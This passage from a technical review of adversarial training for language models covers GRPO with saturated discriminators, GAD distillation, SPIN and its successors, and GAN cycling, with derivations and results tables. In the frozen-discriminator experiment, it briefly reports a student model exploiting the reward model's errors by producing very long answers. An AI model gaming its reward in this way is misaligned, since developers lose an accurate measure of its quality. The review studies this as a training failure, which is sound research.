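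A flat slope doesn't harm a text generator trained with a policy gradient, but the generator needs different scores for different samples. An ideal discriminator still provides them in its logits. If two generated sentences have logits of −14 and −10, their probabilities are 0.0000008 and 0.000045, both practically zero. But the logits show that the density ratio p(x)/q(x) is e⁴, or about 55, times higher for the second sentence.

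An actual discriminator may not learn such differences accurately. For a generated sample, the slope of the discriminator's loss −log(1 − D) with respect to the logit is D. At a logit of −10, D is only 0.000045, so training hardly corrects the score. The discriminator has learned to reject both sentences, but its ranking of them may be close to arbitrary.

### How GRPO treats a saturated referee

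When the discriminator rejects every sample, the effect under GRPO depends on whether the low scores are exactly equal. The calculations below follow from the advantage formula and are not experimental results.

Suppose a yes-or-no referee rejects all eight answers to a prompt. Every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0. Developers add a small constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero, as *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) explains. Because every reward equals the mean, every advantage is exactly 0, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If the referee rejects every answer to every prompt, the model stops learning from the reward.

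A referee that gives scalar scores rarely produces exact ties. The table shows two groups of eight answers, one with nearly identical scores and the other with scores a hundred times further apart.

| Answer | Scores close together | Scores far apart | Advantage in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.03 | −9 | −1.60 |
| 2 | −6.02 | −8 | −1.07 |
| 3 | −6.01 | −7 | −0.53 |
| 4 | −6.00 | −6 | 0 |
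| 5 | −6.00 | −6 | 0 |
| 6 | −5.99 | −5 | +0.53 |
| 7 | −5.98 | −4 | +1.07 |
| 8 | −5.97 | −3 | +1.60 |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so both groups produce the same update. If the reference answer scores +6, the referee confidently rejects all sixteen answers, but the model still receives a full-strength signal.

The signal is useful only if the small differences in score reflect differences in quality. Suppose the referee gives answer 4 an extra 0.05 for an irrelevant feature, such as its formatting. In the first group, answer 4 now has the highest advantage, 1.75. In the second group, its advantage rises only from 0 to 0.02.

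In the most extreme case, seven answers in a group score equally and one scores higher. The higher one receives an advantage of √7, about 2.65, whether it leads by 0.001 or by 1,000, provided the lead is large compared with the small constant. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two answers, the advantages are +1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so only the sign of the difference matters.

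*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same effect in a recommendation system whose reward was the share of people who had named an item. When only one list in a group contained such an item, an item named by one person out of 40 gave that list the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One model's training diverged after about 850 steps, but another trained normally with an added control on length, so the paper treats the problem as a worst case.

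*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that, with a reward model trained on preferences, removing the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the diversity of the answers. The paper's explanation is that this normalisation helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together. An overpowering discriminator is likely to produce rewards that are noisy and close together.

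A related failure occurs when a developer adds a small bonus to a pass-or-fail reward. If every attempt in a group fails, only the bonus differs between attempts, and normalisation enlarges it so that it determines the whole update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that training of language-model agents collapsed in this way. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) reports that *The Dark Room* also showed that the collapse can be prevented by leaving out the division step in normalisation or by dropping groups in which every attempt failed.

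An overly strong discriminator should therefore affect GRPO training differently from SeqGAN training. SeqGAN's generator barely changes when all its sentences score near zero, but a model trained with GRPO on scalar scores keeps changing just as fast, possibly in a direction that has little to do with quality.

### Comparison with the generator's own past

*Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) offered an early remedy for a discriminator that rejects every generated sentence. Its discriminator takes two sentences and estimates the probabilities that the first is better than, worse than, or about as good as the second. During training, it compares each new sentence with one the generator produced earlier. The generator earns a positive reward for an improvement, a negative one for a decline, and nothing for a tie.

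Early in training, for example, the generator wrote "a man holding a suitcase holding a phones." This sentence received a reward of 0.018 from SeqGAN's discriminator, 0.051 from a comparison with a real sentence, and 0.561 from a comparison with "a men 's kitchen and a cow", which the same generator had written earlier. Comparison with its own earlier output can thus give a weak generator a useful reward long before its sentences pass as real.

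The discriminator learns from pairs of sentences. A real sentence is labeled better than a generated one, and two sentences of the same origin are labeled a tie. These labels alone would teach it that all generated sentences are equally bad, so Zhou and colleagues added pairs in which a sentence from late in the generator's pretraining is labeled better than one from early on. These pairs train the discriminator directly to rank generated text, which ordinary training on real and generated samples does not do.

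The method's image captions had a perplexity of 231 under a separate language model, compared with 307 for SeqGAN and 338 for maximum likelihood. When the discriminator compared new sentences only with real ones, perplexity was 277, so both the comparisons and the use of past samples helped. On longer news sentences, the method was the only one of four GANs to improve on maximum likelihood. Human raters also rated its sentences higher than those from maximum likelihood, with scores of 3.84 against 2.96 on captions and 2.65 against 2.35 on news.

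Maximum likelihood still had the better Fréchet distance, at 0.043 against 0.051 on captions and 0.079 against 0.137 on news. Without a temperature sweep, it is hard to know how much of the quality gain came from lower entropy. The experiment is better evidence that the method restores a missing reward than that it beats maximum likelihood.

### Generative adversarial distillation

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, applied adversarial training to much larger models. Their method, GAD, needs only the teacher's text. The student is the generator, and the teacher's answers are the reference data. (RARO trains a reasoning model and a critic adversarially in a similar way, without a task-specific verifier, according to *Right in the Right Way*.)

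The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns an unbounded score s. Its loss is

−log σ(s(teacher's answer) − s(student's answer))

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, the usual choice for training reward models on preference pairs. The teacher's answer always plays the part of the preferred response. Training has two stages:

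1. For one pass through the data, the student learns from the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood, while the discriminator learns to separate the student's answers from the teacher's.
2. For two more passes, the student writes eight answers to each prompt and GRPO trains it on their scores. The discriminator continues to learn from the new answers, each paired with the same teacher answer.

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, OpenAI's proprietary model. The training data were its answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The students were open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues compared GAD with supervised distillation, which trains the student by maximum likelihood on the teacher's answers for all three passes. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, wrote a reference answer to each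 test question and scored the student's answer against it.

| Student | Score before distillation | Supervised distillation | GAD | Tokens per answer, supervised | Tokens per answer, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
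| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

These are the results on held-out LMSYS questions, where the teacher scored 51.7 with an average of 329 tokens. GAD also beat supervised distillation for every student on three other sets of questions. On those sets, supervised distillation barely improved the Qwen models and sometimes made them worse. Human raters compared three of the students on LMSYS questions. GAD won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30 per cent in almost every pairing.

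Two further experiments suggest what the student learns. Supervised distillation scored lower than GAD but reproduced more of the teacher's short phrases. In a toy experiment, the teacher was a distribution over the numbers 0 to 9 with several peaks, and the student could represent only one. Maximum likelihood spread the student's probability over all the teacher's peaks, while GAD concentrated it on peaks the student could reach. A small student cannot match everything a large teacher does, so concentrating may help, but it also reduces variety.

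### Limits of the evaluation

GPT-4o's scores are a limited measure of how well a student imitates its teacher. On the Vicuna question set, the 14B student scored 50.0 before any distillation, while its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 49.9. After GAD, the student scored above its teacher on all four sets. GPT-4o's scores therefore don't measure the same thing as the discriminator, which rewards resemblance to GPT-5-Chat.

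GAD's improvement may come partly from longer answers, which model judges often favour. Its answers to LMSYS questions were 13 to 38 per cent longer than those from supervised distillation, and further from the teacher's average length. The Qwen students, whose answers lengthened most, also had the largest gains. Human raters may favour longer answers too, so the human evaluation does not rule out this explanation.

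The choice of checkpoint adds to the uncertainty. Ye and colleagues saved the model every 50 steps, in runs of about 2,400 steps, and reported the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable answer lengths. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates the result, especially for a method whose scores fluctuate more. Excluding checkpoints with unacceptable answer lengths could also hide a run that went wrong later. An independent test would be more convincing, and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) later re-ran GAD under three other judges.

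### Signs of overpowering in recent systems

Ye and colleagues varied the balance between student and discriminator in their ablations. The table shows GPT-4o scores on LMSYS questions and the average score on the other three sets.

| Student and version | LMSYS | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7B, no warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7B, no warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
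| 7B, larger discriminator (14B) | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| 3B, full GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B, larger discriminator (7B) | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| 3B, ordinary classification loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |

Without its warm-up, the student starts further from the teacher and scores lower. Ye and colleagues attribute the lower score to the discriminator easily telling the two apart. A larger discriminator did not help. These results fit the explanation that a discriminator can be too strong, but the differences are small, and every version of GAD with a strong discriminator still scored higher than supervised distillation.

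In this experiment, a discriminator that was too weak did more damage than one that was too strong. The largest loss for the 7B student came from removing the discriminator's warm-up. Without it, the discriminator starts too weak, and its early scores reflect little of the difference between teacher and student. On the other three sets, the student scored lower than it had before distillation.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, found a much larger effect of the starting gap. They trained models that answer questions about images in three stages: supervised training, adversarial training with a discriminator like GAD's, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. All three stages together raised a 4B model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 59.7 to 66.2 per cent. Without the supervised stage, accuracy fell to 49.4 per cent. They report that in that case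 the discriminator could trivially tell the two sources apart and the model drifted towards degenerate output.

The model's accuracy fell by ten points. If the signal had merely vanished, accuracy should have stayed near its starting level and then risen in the last stage. GRPO may have turned meaningless score differences into full-sized updates, which would explain the loss, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. They had also removed the usual penalty that would have limited the model's drift from its starting point.

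GAD also did poorly on mathematics in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It raised a 4B student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 24.2 to 27.5 per cent. With the same student and training problems, rewards from a model judge raised it to 62.5 per cent. The difference could arise because the discriminator saturated, or because it rewarded the teacher's style, which a student can copy without solving more problems. The paper's own method reached 65.0 per cent. It gives the judge explicit criteria based on the differences between the teacher's and the student's answers, partly because a criterion that all of the student's answers fail provides no signal.

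Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, identified a weakness in the Bradley–Terry loss itself. The loss compares the student's answers only with the teacher's, while GRPO compares them with one another. For a given average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 0. The average loss is 0.127 if two student answers both score −2, but 0.181 if they score −1 and −3.

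Cui and colleagues measured the spread of scores within groups of answers during a 1,500-step GAD run with a 3B student. In about 8.5 per cent of groups, the standard deviation was less than 15 per cent of the standard deviation across all answers at that step. In about 15 per cent of groups, it was less than 25 per cent. These shares hardly changed during training, so most groups kept a reasonable spread throughout. The measurements cover only the size of the differences between scores, not whether the ranking is right.

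Cui and colleagues added a term to the discriminator's loss that pushes each group's scores towards a fixed spread. The share of groups with nearly equal scores fell below 2 per cent, and they report consistent gains over GAD. But the term also separates the scores of answers of equal quality, so it cannot by itself make the ranking correct.

### Freezing the discriminator

A developer could keep the discriminator from becoming too strong by stopping its training. Ye and colleagues tried a version of this. They trained a student on the teacher's answers for one pass, froze it, and trained a discriminator on the student's output for two passes. Then they froze the discriminator and used it as the reward.

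After about 300 steps, the student exploited the frozen discriminator's errors by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, very different from the teacher's. The discriminator had learned to recognise the original student's answers and could not adjust when the student began to write differently. GAD keeps training the discriminator on the student's latest answers, so the discriminator can learn to penalise length when answers grow too long. Ye and colleagues saw no such runaway growth in the GAD run, although the students' final answers to LMSYS questions were still 13 to 33 per cent longer than the teacher's.

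## When real and generated text can no longer be told apart

As a generator's output approaches the reference data, the discriminator's scores approach 1/2 and give less and less indication of what to change. This state, parity, is the intended end of GAN training. But scores also settle near 1/2 when the discriminator lacks the capacity to detect a remaining difference, so parity alone does not establish that the two distributions match.

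### Telling success from blindness

In the earlier example with two outputs, the generator eventually produces A as often as it appears in the real data. From then on, no discriminator of any size can do better than chance.

A discriminator can be blind to a difference between real and generated text. Suppose that real texts are either "A A" or "B B", equally often, and that a generator choosing each word independently produces "A A", "A B", "B A" and "B B" equally often. Half of the generator's output then never occurs in real text. A discriminator that scores each word separately still gives every text a score of 1/2, because A and B are equally common at both positions in both sources. A discriminator that reads the two words together can reject "A B" and "B A" and classify 75 per cent of texts correctly.

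The original discriminator can score at chance either because the generated text matches real text or because it misses the differences. To find out which, a developer can freeze the generator and train a more capable discriminator on fresh samples, much as Arjovsky and Bottou did for images. If the new discriminator does better than chance, the original had missed differences. If it doesn't, it becomes more likely that the generated text matches real text, although a still stronger discriminator might find a difference.

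At parity, the remaining differences in score are mostly noise, which GRPO enlarges in its updates, as it does when the referee is saturated. A referee that can declare a tie, as RARO's can, at least doesn't have to pick a winner at random.

### SPIN: one model as both players

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a method with no separate discriminator. In each round, the new version of a language model (the "main player") learns to distinguish reference answers from answers generated by its previous version (the "opponent"). The main player then becomes the opponent for the next round.

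Write p(y) for the probability of an answer y in the reference data and qₜ(y) for its probability under the opponent in round t. Both depend on the prompt, which the formulas below leave out. The derivation has four steps:

1. Train the main player. A scoring function f should give a reference answer y a higher score than the opponent's answer y′ to the same prompt. It minimises the average of ℓ(f(y) − f(y′)), where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). GAD's discriminator has the same loss.
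2. Update the opponent. The new distribution q should score highly but stay close to the old one, so it maximises Σ q(y) f(y) − λ · KL(q ‖ qₜ), where λ controls the penalty for moving away. The solution is q(y) ∝ qₜ(y) · exp[f(y)/λ], where ∝ means "proportional to".
3. Allow only scoring functions of the form f(y) = λ log[q_θ(y)/qₜ(y)], where q_θ is a language model with parameters θ. Putting this into the solution from step 2 gives q = q_θ. The trained main player is therefore already the best new opponent.
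4. Put the same formula into the loss from step 1, which gives

L(θ) = average of ℓ(λ log[q_θ(y)/qₜ(y)] − λ log[q_θ(y′)/qₜ(y′)])

SPIN trains the model to widen the gap in score between the reference answer and the model's earlier answer. Each answer's score depends on how much its probability has changed since the previous version of the model. Both answers are fixed texts whose probabilities the model can compute, so SPIN needs neither a policy gradient nor blends of words.

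SPIN's loss has the same form as that of direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. SPIN needs no preference judgments because it always treats the reference answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. It also repeats the process with new answers, while basic DPO uses one fixed set of pairs.

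### When SPIN stops

Chen and colleagues prove that if the model already matches the reference data, its current parameters minimise the loss. y and y′ then come from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely to occur in either order. The average of ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) is never below ℓ(0) = log 2, and leaving the model unchanged achieves this value. If the model doesn't match the data, then for a small enough λ some other parameters give a lower loss, so training can continue.

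The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the reference data exactly, which rules out a main player that can't detect remaining differences between real and generated text. Without this assumption, SPIN can stop too early. In the two-word example, a model that chooses each word independently also scores each word independently when it serves as the main player. The loss is then lowest when the model doesn't change, although half of its output is wrong.

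More generally, SPIN can miss the same differences as maximum likelihood. At the start of a round, the average gradient of its loss is λ/2 times the maximum-likelihood gradient on the reference answers. The term for the model's own answers drops out because ∇ log q averages to zero over a model's own output. So if maximum likelihood can no longer improve the model, SPIN's average gradient at this point is also zero. Any advantage over further supervised training must come from later steps in the round, the limited number of samples, or different training settings.

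The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a model close to the data will get closer. If the model is flexible enough and each round reaches the exact minimum, Chen and colleagues show that

qₜ₊₁(y) ∝ qₜ(y) · [p(y)/qₜ(y)]^(1/λ)

The table applies this formula to the two-output example, in which the correct probability of A is 0.80.

| λ | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
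| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

When λ is below 0.5, the error grows with every round. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their training, so their model would have overshot badly if it had reached the minimum. Presumably it didn't, because they used a low learning rate and only two passes through the data per round. They raised λ to 5 for the last round, when they considered the model close to convergence.

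### SPIN's results by round

SPIN started with Zephyr-7B, a version of the open model Mistral-7B already trained with supervision on UltraChat200k, a collection of 200,000 chatbot conversations. It reused 50,000 prompts and answers from that collection. The table gives the average score on six standard tests and the individual scores on two of them, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats common falsehoods).

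| Round | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 |
| 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 |
| 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 |
| 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 |
| 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 |

Another pass of supervised training on UltraChat200k lowered the average to 57.23. DPO with about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4 raised it to 61.31, less than two rounds of SPIN did. Training for longer on the first round's answers did not match the second round, so generating new answers mattered.

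The gains shrank from 2.66 points to 0.19, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the model had reached a limit. But they had cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised λ fiftyfold for the final round. Both changes make the updates smaller, so the gains might have shrunk even if the model was still far from parity.

One example from Chen and colleagues suggests that differences remained. The prompt asks how the economic growth of the English town of Horsham compares with that of nearby towns. The reference answer includes a disclaimer about having no access to current data. The round 3 model's answer opens with a similar disclaimer but then gives growth forecasts from a supposed 2019 report. A single example is weak evidence, and they did not train a separate discriminator to check whether the two sources still differed.

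### SPACE and the vanishing gap

Two later papers from one research group reran SPIN for five rounds, and in both its average score peaked in the third. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from Mistral-7B. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method called T-SPIN, started from Zephyr-7B. Both used 50,000 reference answers from UltraChat200k. The table shows each model's average score on ten tests, which were not the same ten for both models.

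| Round | SPIN on Mistral | SPACE on Mistral | SPIN on Zephyr | T-SPIN on Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48.42 | 48.42 | 38.56 | 38.56 |
| 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 40.07 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 39.84 | 42.56 |
| 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 41.14 | 42.79 |
| 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 40.92 | 43.23 |
| 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 40.62 | 43.47 |

SPIN's results on single tests varied more. On GSM8K, the Mistral model scored 38.3, 32.9, 40.3, 34.9 and 34.7 in successive rounds.

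SPACE kept improving with the same starting model and the same number of reference answers, so SPIN probably stopped improving before its answers matched the reference data. This evidence is indirect, because the tests measure ability rather than closeness to the reference data. A lack of capacity doesn't explain the plateau, because both methods use the same network to tell the answers apart. The cause is more likely the loss or the training settings.

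Both papers attribute the problem to the loss, arguing that if the model's answer y′ becomes identical to the reference answer y, the two terms cancel and the loss is constant, so any parameters are equally good. This is true of a single pair of identical answers. But samples from two matching distributions usually still differ, and Chen and colleagues' proof shows that when the distributions match, the loss has a minimum at the current parameters.

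But this minimum can be very shallow. Suppose a model has reached the correct probability of 0.80 for A and drifts to 0.92. With λ at 0.1, SPIN's loss rises by only 0.0004, compared with 0.071 for the maximum-likelihood loss. Such a small increase barely pulls the model back, so noise from a limited number of samples could easily move it away. With λ at 1, SPIN's loss rises by 0.043. A larger λ might therefore prevent much of the instability without a new method.

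SPACE replaces the loss with noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique that learns a distribution by training a classifier to separate real data from samples of a known one. The known distribution here is the previous version of the model. Write r(y) = log[q_θ(y)/qₜ(y)]. With one generated answer per reference answer, SPACE minimises

−average of log σ(r(y)) − average of log σ(−r(y′))

This is the loss of the original GAN discriminator, with r as its logit. The discriminator's score is q_θ(y)/[q_θ(y) + qₜ(y)], and the ideal score is p(y)/[p(y) + qₜ(y)], so the best q_θ is p. In the drift example, this loss rises by 0.044, about as much as SPIN's loss does when λ = 1.

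SPACE also treats the reference answers and the model's own answers separately. SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between them, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the model's own answers lose more. Wang and colleagues observed this in the first round of SPIN, where the reference answers became less probable, whereas under SPACE they became more probable.

Generating three answers for each reference answer raised SPACE's first-round average from 50.18 to 51.25, and generating seven raised it to 51.06. The advantage had disappeared by the third round, and with seven answers a round took about 18 hours instead of four hours.

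### T-SPIN and the original model's answers

T-SPIN adds the answer y₀ that the original model gave before any self-play. Its loss is the average of

ℓ(α log q_θ(y) − α log q_θ(y′)) + β · ℓ(α log q_θ(y′) − α log q_θ(y₀))

The first term favours reference answers over the latest answers, and the second favours the latest answers over the original ones. Wang and colleagues expected the second term to keep training stable once the first provided little signal. They used α = 1 and, after the first round, β = 0.1.

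T-SPIN replaces SPIN's KL penalty with a reward for high entropy, which removes the previous version's probabilities from the loss. In SPIN, an answer scores highly if it has become more probable, even if the model still rarely produces it. If the log probability of a reference answer rises from −60 to −58 and that of the model's own answer falls from −40 to −41, the reference answer has the higher score but remains far less likely. In nearly half of the training pairs in SPIN's second round, the reference answer had the higher score but the lower probability.

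After two rounds, T-SPIN scored 42.56 with 50,000 reference answers, slightly above the 42.01 that supervised training reached with all 200,000. Without the original model's answers, T-SPIN reached 41.79 after five rounds. That was still higher than SPIN's best score, so part of the improvement came from the other change.

But the new loss lacks SPIN's guarantee that training stops when the model matches the data. At that point y and y′ are interchangeable, so the first term is lowest when all answers are equally probable. In the two-output example, minimising this term would move the model's probability of A from the correct 0.80 to 0.50. Minimising both terms together would move it to 0.58, if the original model produced A with probability 0.2. T-SPIN's good results therefore probably depend on ending each round long before the loss reaches its minimum.

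### Playing against several past versions

In SPIN's published algorithm, all the rejected answers come from the latest version of the model, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments, every round after the first also reused the previous round's answers. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues tested whether this mattered in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024), using the small model Gemma-2B. Over three rounds, the average score on six tests stayed flat when the answers came only from the latest version (46.63, 46.57, 46.69) and rose when they came from the last two versions (46.65, 47.19, 47.60).

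This may explain some of the decline in the two reruns. Both appear to have trained SPIN only on the latest version's answers, so they may have left out something that kept the original experiments stable.

Both of Alami and colleagues' runs had an additional KL penalty for moving away from the original model, q₀. The penalty has the same effect as replacing qₜ in the loss with a geometric mixture proportional to qₜ^a · q₀^(1−a). They set a to 0.95 because values below 0.8 kept the model too close to its starting point to improve much. The penalty seemed to help on questions about the humanities and science.

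Alami and colleagues also tried fictitious play, an idea from game theory in which a player responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies. For SPIN, this means drawing rejected answers equally from every earlier version of the model. Writing and science improved somewhat, but reasoning got slightly worse with the KL penalty. They considered the method promising from the third round onwards.

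Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, use past versions on both sides. The last three versions supply the rejected answers. The current model also forms three main players, each of which measures how probabilities have changed since one of those versions. Two kinds of weights adjust the training:

- For each pair of answers, a main player counts for more if it separates the two poorly. If three players have margins of 2, 1 and 0 between the reference answer and the generated one, their weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 at a typical setting of the formula (γ = 1).
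- If a reference answer has not become more probable than it was under an earlier version, its score gets a larger weight. This counteracts the fall in probability that also occurred in the SPACE experiments.

Li and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier methods on several models. Their own run of SPIN on Qwen2.5-1.5B was fairly stable. Its average score on one set of tests rose in each of four rounds, from 56.28 to 57.61. On a harder set, the average rose from 13.40 to 14.34 over three rounds and then fell to 14.14. SPIN's instability seems to depend on the model, the tests and the training details.

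### What SPIN shares with GANs

SPIN's main player, like a GAN discriminator, is learned, changes during training and compares the model's output with reference data. The argument from precedent therefore applies to it. As in a GAN, the ideal score is a logarithm of the density ratio p/q, up to a constant for each prompt, and the signal weakens as the ratio approaches 1. SPIN also has the same risk of training only against the latest opponent.

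Yet SPIN avoids two of the main problems of language GANs. It trains on the probabilities of fixed texts, which removes the noise of a policy gradient. Its discriminator also cannot overpower its generator, because the same parameters define both. If the main player separates a pair of answers easily, the loss for that pair flattens, and the next round supplies new answers. The instability in the reruns was also mild, with SPIN's worst average 0.6 points below the starting model, whereas some language GANs failed completely.

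The tradeoff is that SPIN has no independent check. A separate discriminator might detect a pattern that the language model cannot represent, as in the two-word example, but SPIN's main player has the same limitations as the model it evaluates. A plateau in SPIN is therefore weak evidence that the model matches its data.

Even a completely successful model would only reproduce the reference data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits the model's performance. Their experiments used conversations from UltraChat, which OpenAI's Turbo models had generated, so the limit was set by those models rather than by humans. In practice, SPIN was a form of distillation from a stronger model, like GAD. Going beyond the source would require better reference data or a referee that works without reference data.

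## When the discriminator forgets earlier failures

A GAN discriminator normally trains on the generator's latest output and not on older output. It can therefore lose the ability to reject a fault it once recognised, and the generator can then score well with that fault again. This pattern is called cycling: the generator moves from one kind of output to another and returns to an earlier kind once the discriminator has stopped training against it.

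### The smallest case of cycling

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to two numbers. In their Dirac-GAN, every real example is the number 0, and the generator always produces its only parameter, θ. The discriminator multiplies a sample by its own only parameter, ψ, so real examples score 0 and generated ones score ψθ. With the simplest loss, the generator tries to raise ψθ and the discriminator tries to lower it. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generated number matches the real one and the discriminator gives every number the same score.

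If both players take a gradient step of size h at the same time, the updates are

θ_new = θ + hψ

ψ_new = ψ − hθ

Squaring and adding the two lines gives

θ_new² + ψ_new² = (1 + h²) · (θ² + ψ²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5 per cent per step, wherever the players start. The table shows a game that starts with θ = 1 and ψ = 0.

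| Step | Generated number θ | Discriminator's slope ψ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −1.08 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | 0.06 | 1.17 |
| 47 | −0.04 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | 0.01 | 1.37 |

By step 16 the generator has almost reached the correct answer. But the discriminator's slope is then near its steepest, because every earlier step trained it to give positive numbers low scores. The slope pushes the generator on into negative numbers, the discriminator slowly reverses, and the generator comes back. After 63 steps the generator produces a positive number again, further from the correct answer than at the start.

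Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't make it converge. Mescheder and colleagues proved that even with infinitely small steps, θ and ψ circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. When the players updated in turn, as in ordinary GAN training, the game settled into stable cycles in their experiments. Extra discriminator updates between generator updates did not produce convergence either. The original GAN loss has the same problem, but the parameters move away more slowly near the equilibrium, where each simultaneous update with a step size of 0.1 increases their distance from it by about 0.12 per cent.

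### Penalties that restore convergence

Nothing in this game rewards the discriminator for returning to a flat score. Even if the generator starts at exactly 0, every value of ψ is equally good for the discriminator, and any value other than 0 pushes the generator away. A penalty of (γ/2)ψ² on the discriminator supplies the missing pull. The discriminator's update becomes

ψ_new = ψ − hθ − hγψ

With h = 0.1 and γ = 1, the players spiral inwards, and their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by an average of 4.6 per cent per step. At γ = 2, the rotation disappears and both numbers converge directly to the equilibrium.

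In a full-sized GAN, the corresponding penalty is the average squared slope of the discriminator's score, measured at either real or generated samples. Mescheder and colleagues proved that with either version, training converges if it starts close enough to equilibrium and takes small steps. The proof assumes the generator can reproduce the data exactly and the discriminator can detect any deviation. Adding random noise to real and generated samples, as Arjovsky and Bottou suggested, also makes the Dirac-GAN converge under the original loss.

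The Wasserstein GAN fails this test when its critic gets a fixed number of updates per generator update. So does its popular variant with a gradient penalty, which pulls the critic's slope towards 1 instead of 0. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that this variant works well in practice, so failure on the Dirac-GAN doesn't rule out useful results. They also tried their own penalty on an image dataset with 1,000 categories. Training remained stable with the penalty but soon ended in mode collapse without one.

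These penalties don't transfer easily to text, because a generator trained with a policy gradient never uses the discriminator's slope. The theory is more favourable to text in one respect, because unpenalised training can converge near the equilibrium when the generator and the data have the same support, as a language model and real text do in principle. In practice, though, almost all the probability lies on a tiny fraction of possible texts. Mescheder and colleagues warn that in the comparable case for images, the generator and discriminator still rotate strongly around the equilibrium, and convergence may require impractically small steps.

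### Forgetting in larger discriminators

The Dirac-GAN's discriminator has only one parameter, so it has no capacity to store past failures. It can lower the score of positive numbers only by raising the score of negative ones. A neural network could reject both, so a second mechanism must explain why large discriminators also let the generator's old faults return.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, proposed that GAN discriminators suffer from catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. Classifier training ordinarily assumes that examples keep coming from the same distribution. In a GAN, every generator update changes the distribution of generated samples, so the discriminator faces a series of slightly different tasks. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode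 Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) independently proposed the same view.

Liang and colleagues demonstrated the cycle with real data that form eight small clusters arranged in a circle. The generator produced points near only one cluster. After the discriminator learned to reject them, the generator moved to the next cluster. It continued clockwise until it returned to its starting cluster, where the discriminator had earlier learned to reject its points.

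They also measured forgetting directly. They trained a GAN on images of handwritten digits and, at regular intervals, saved a dataset of 70,000 generated images. Then they trained a fresh discriminator on these datasets in order, without returning to earlier ones. Each time it trained on a new dataset, its accuracy on the previous ones dropped sharply. This test somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the discriminator trained to convergence on each dataset, whereas in normal GAN training it takes only one or a few steps before the generator changes.

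Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, limits changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier versions of the generator. It adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

(λ/2) · Σᵢ Sᵢ · (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²

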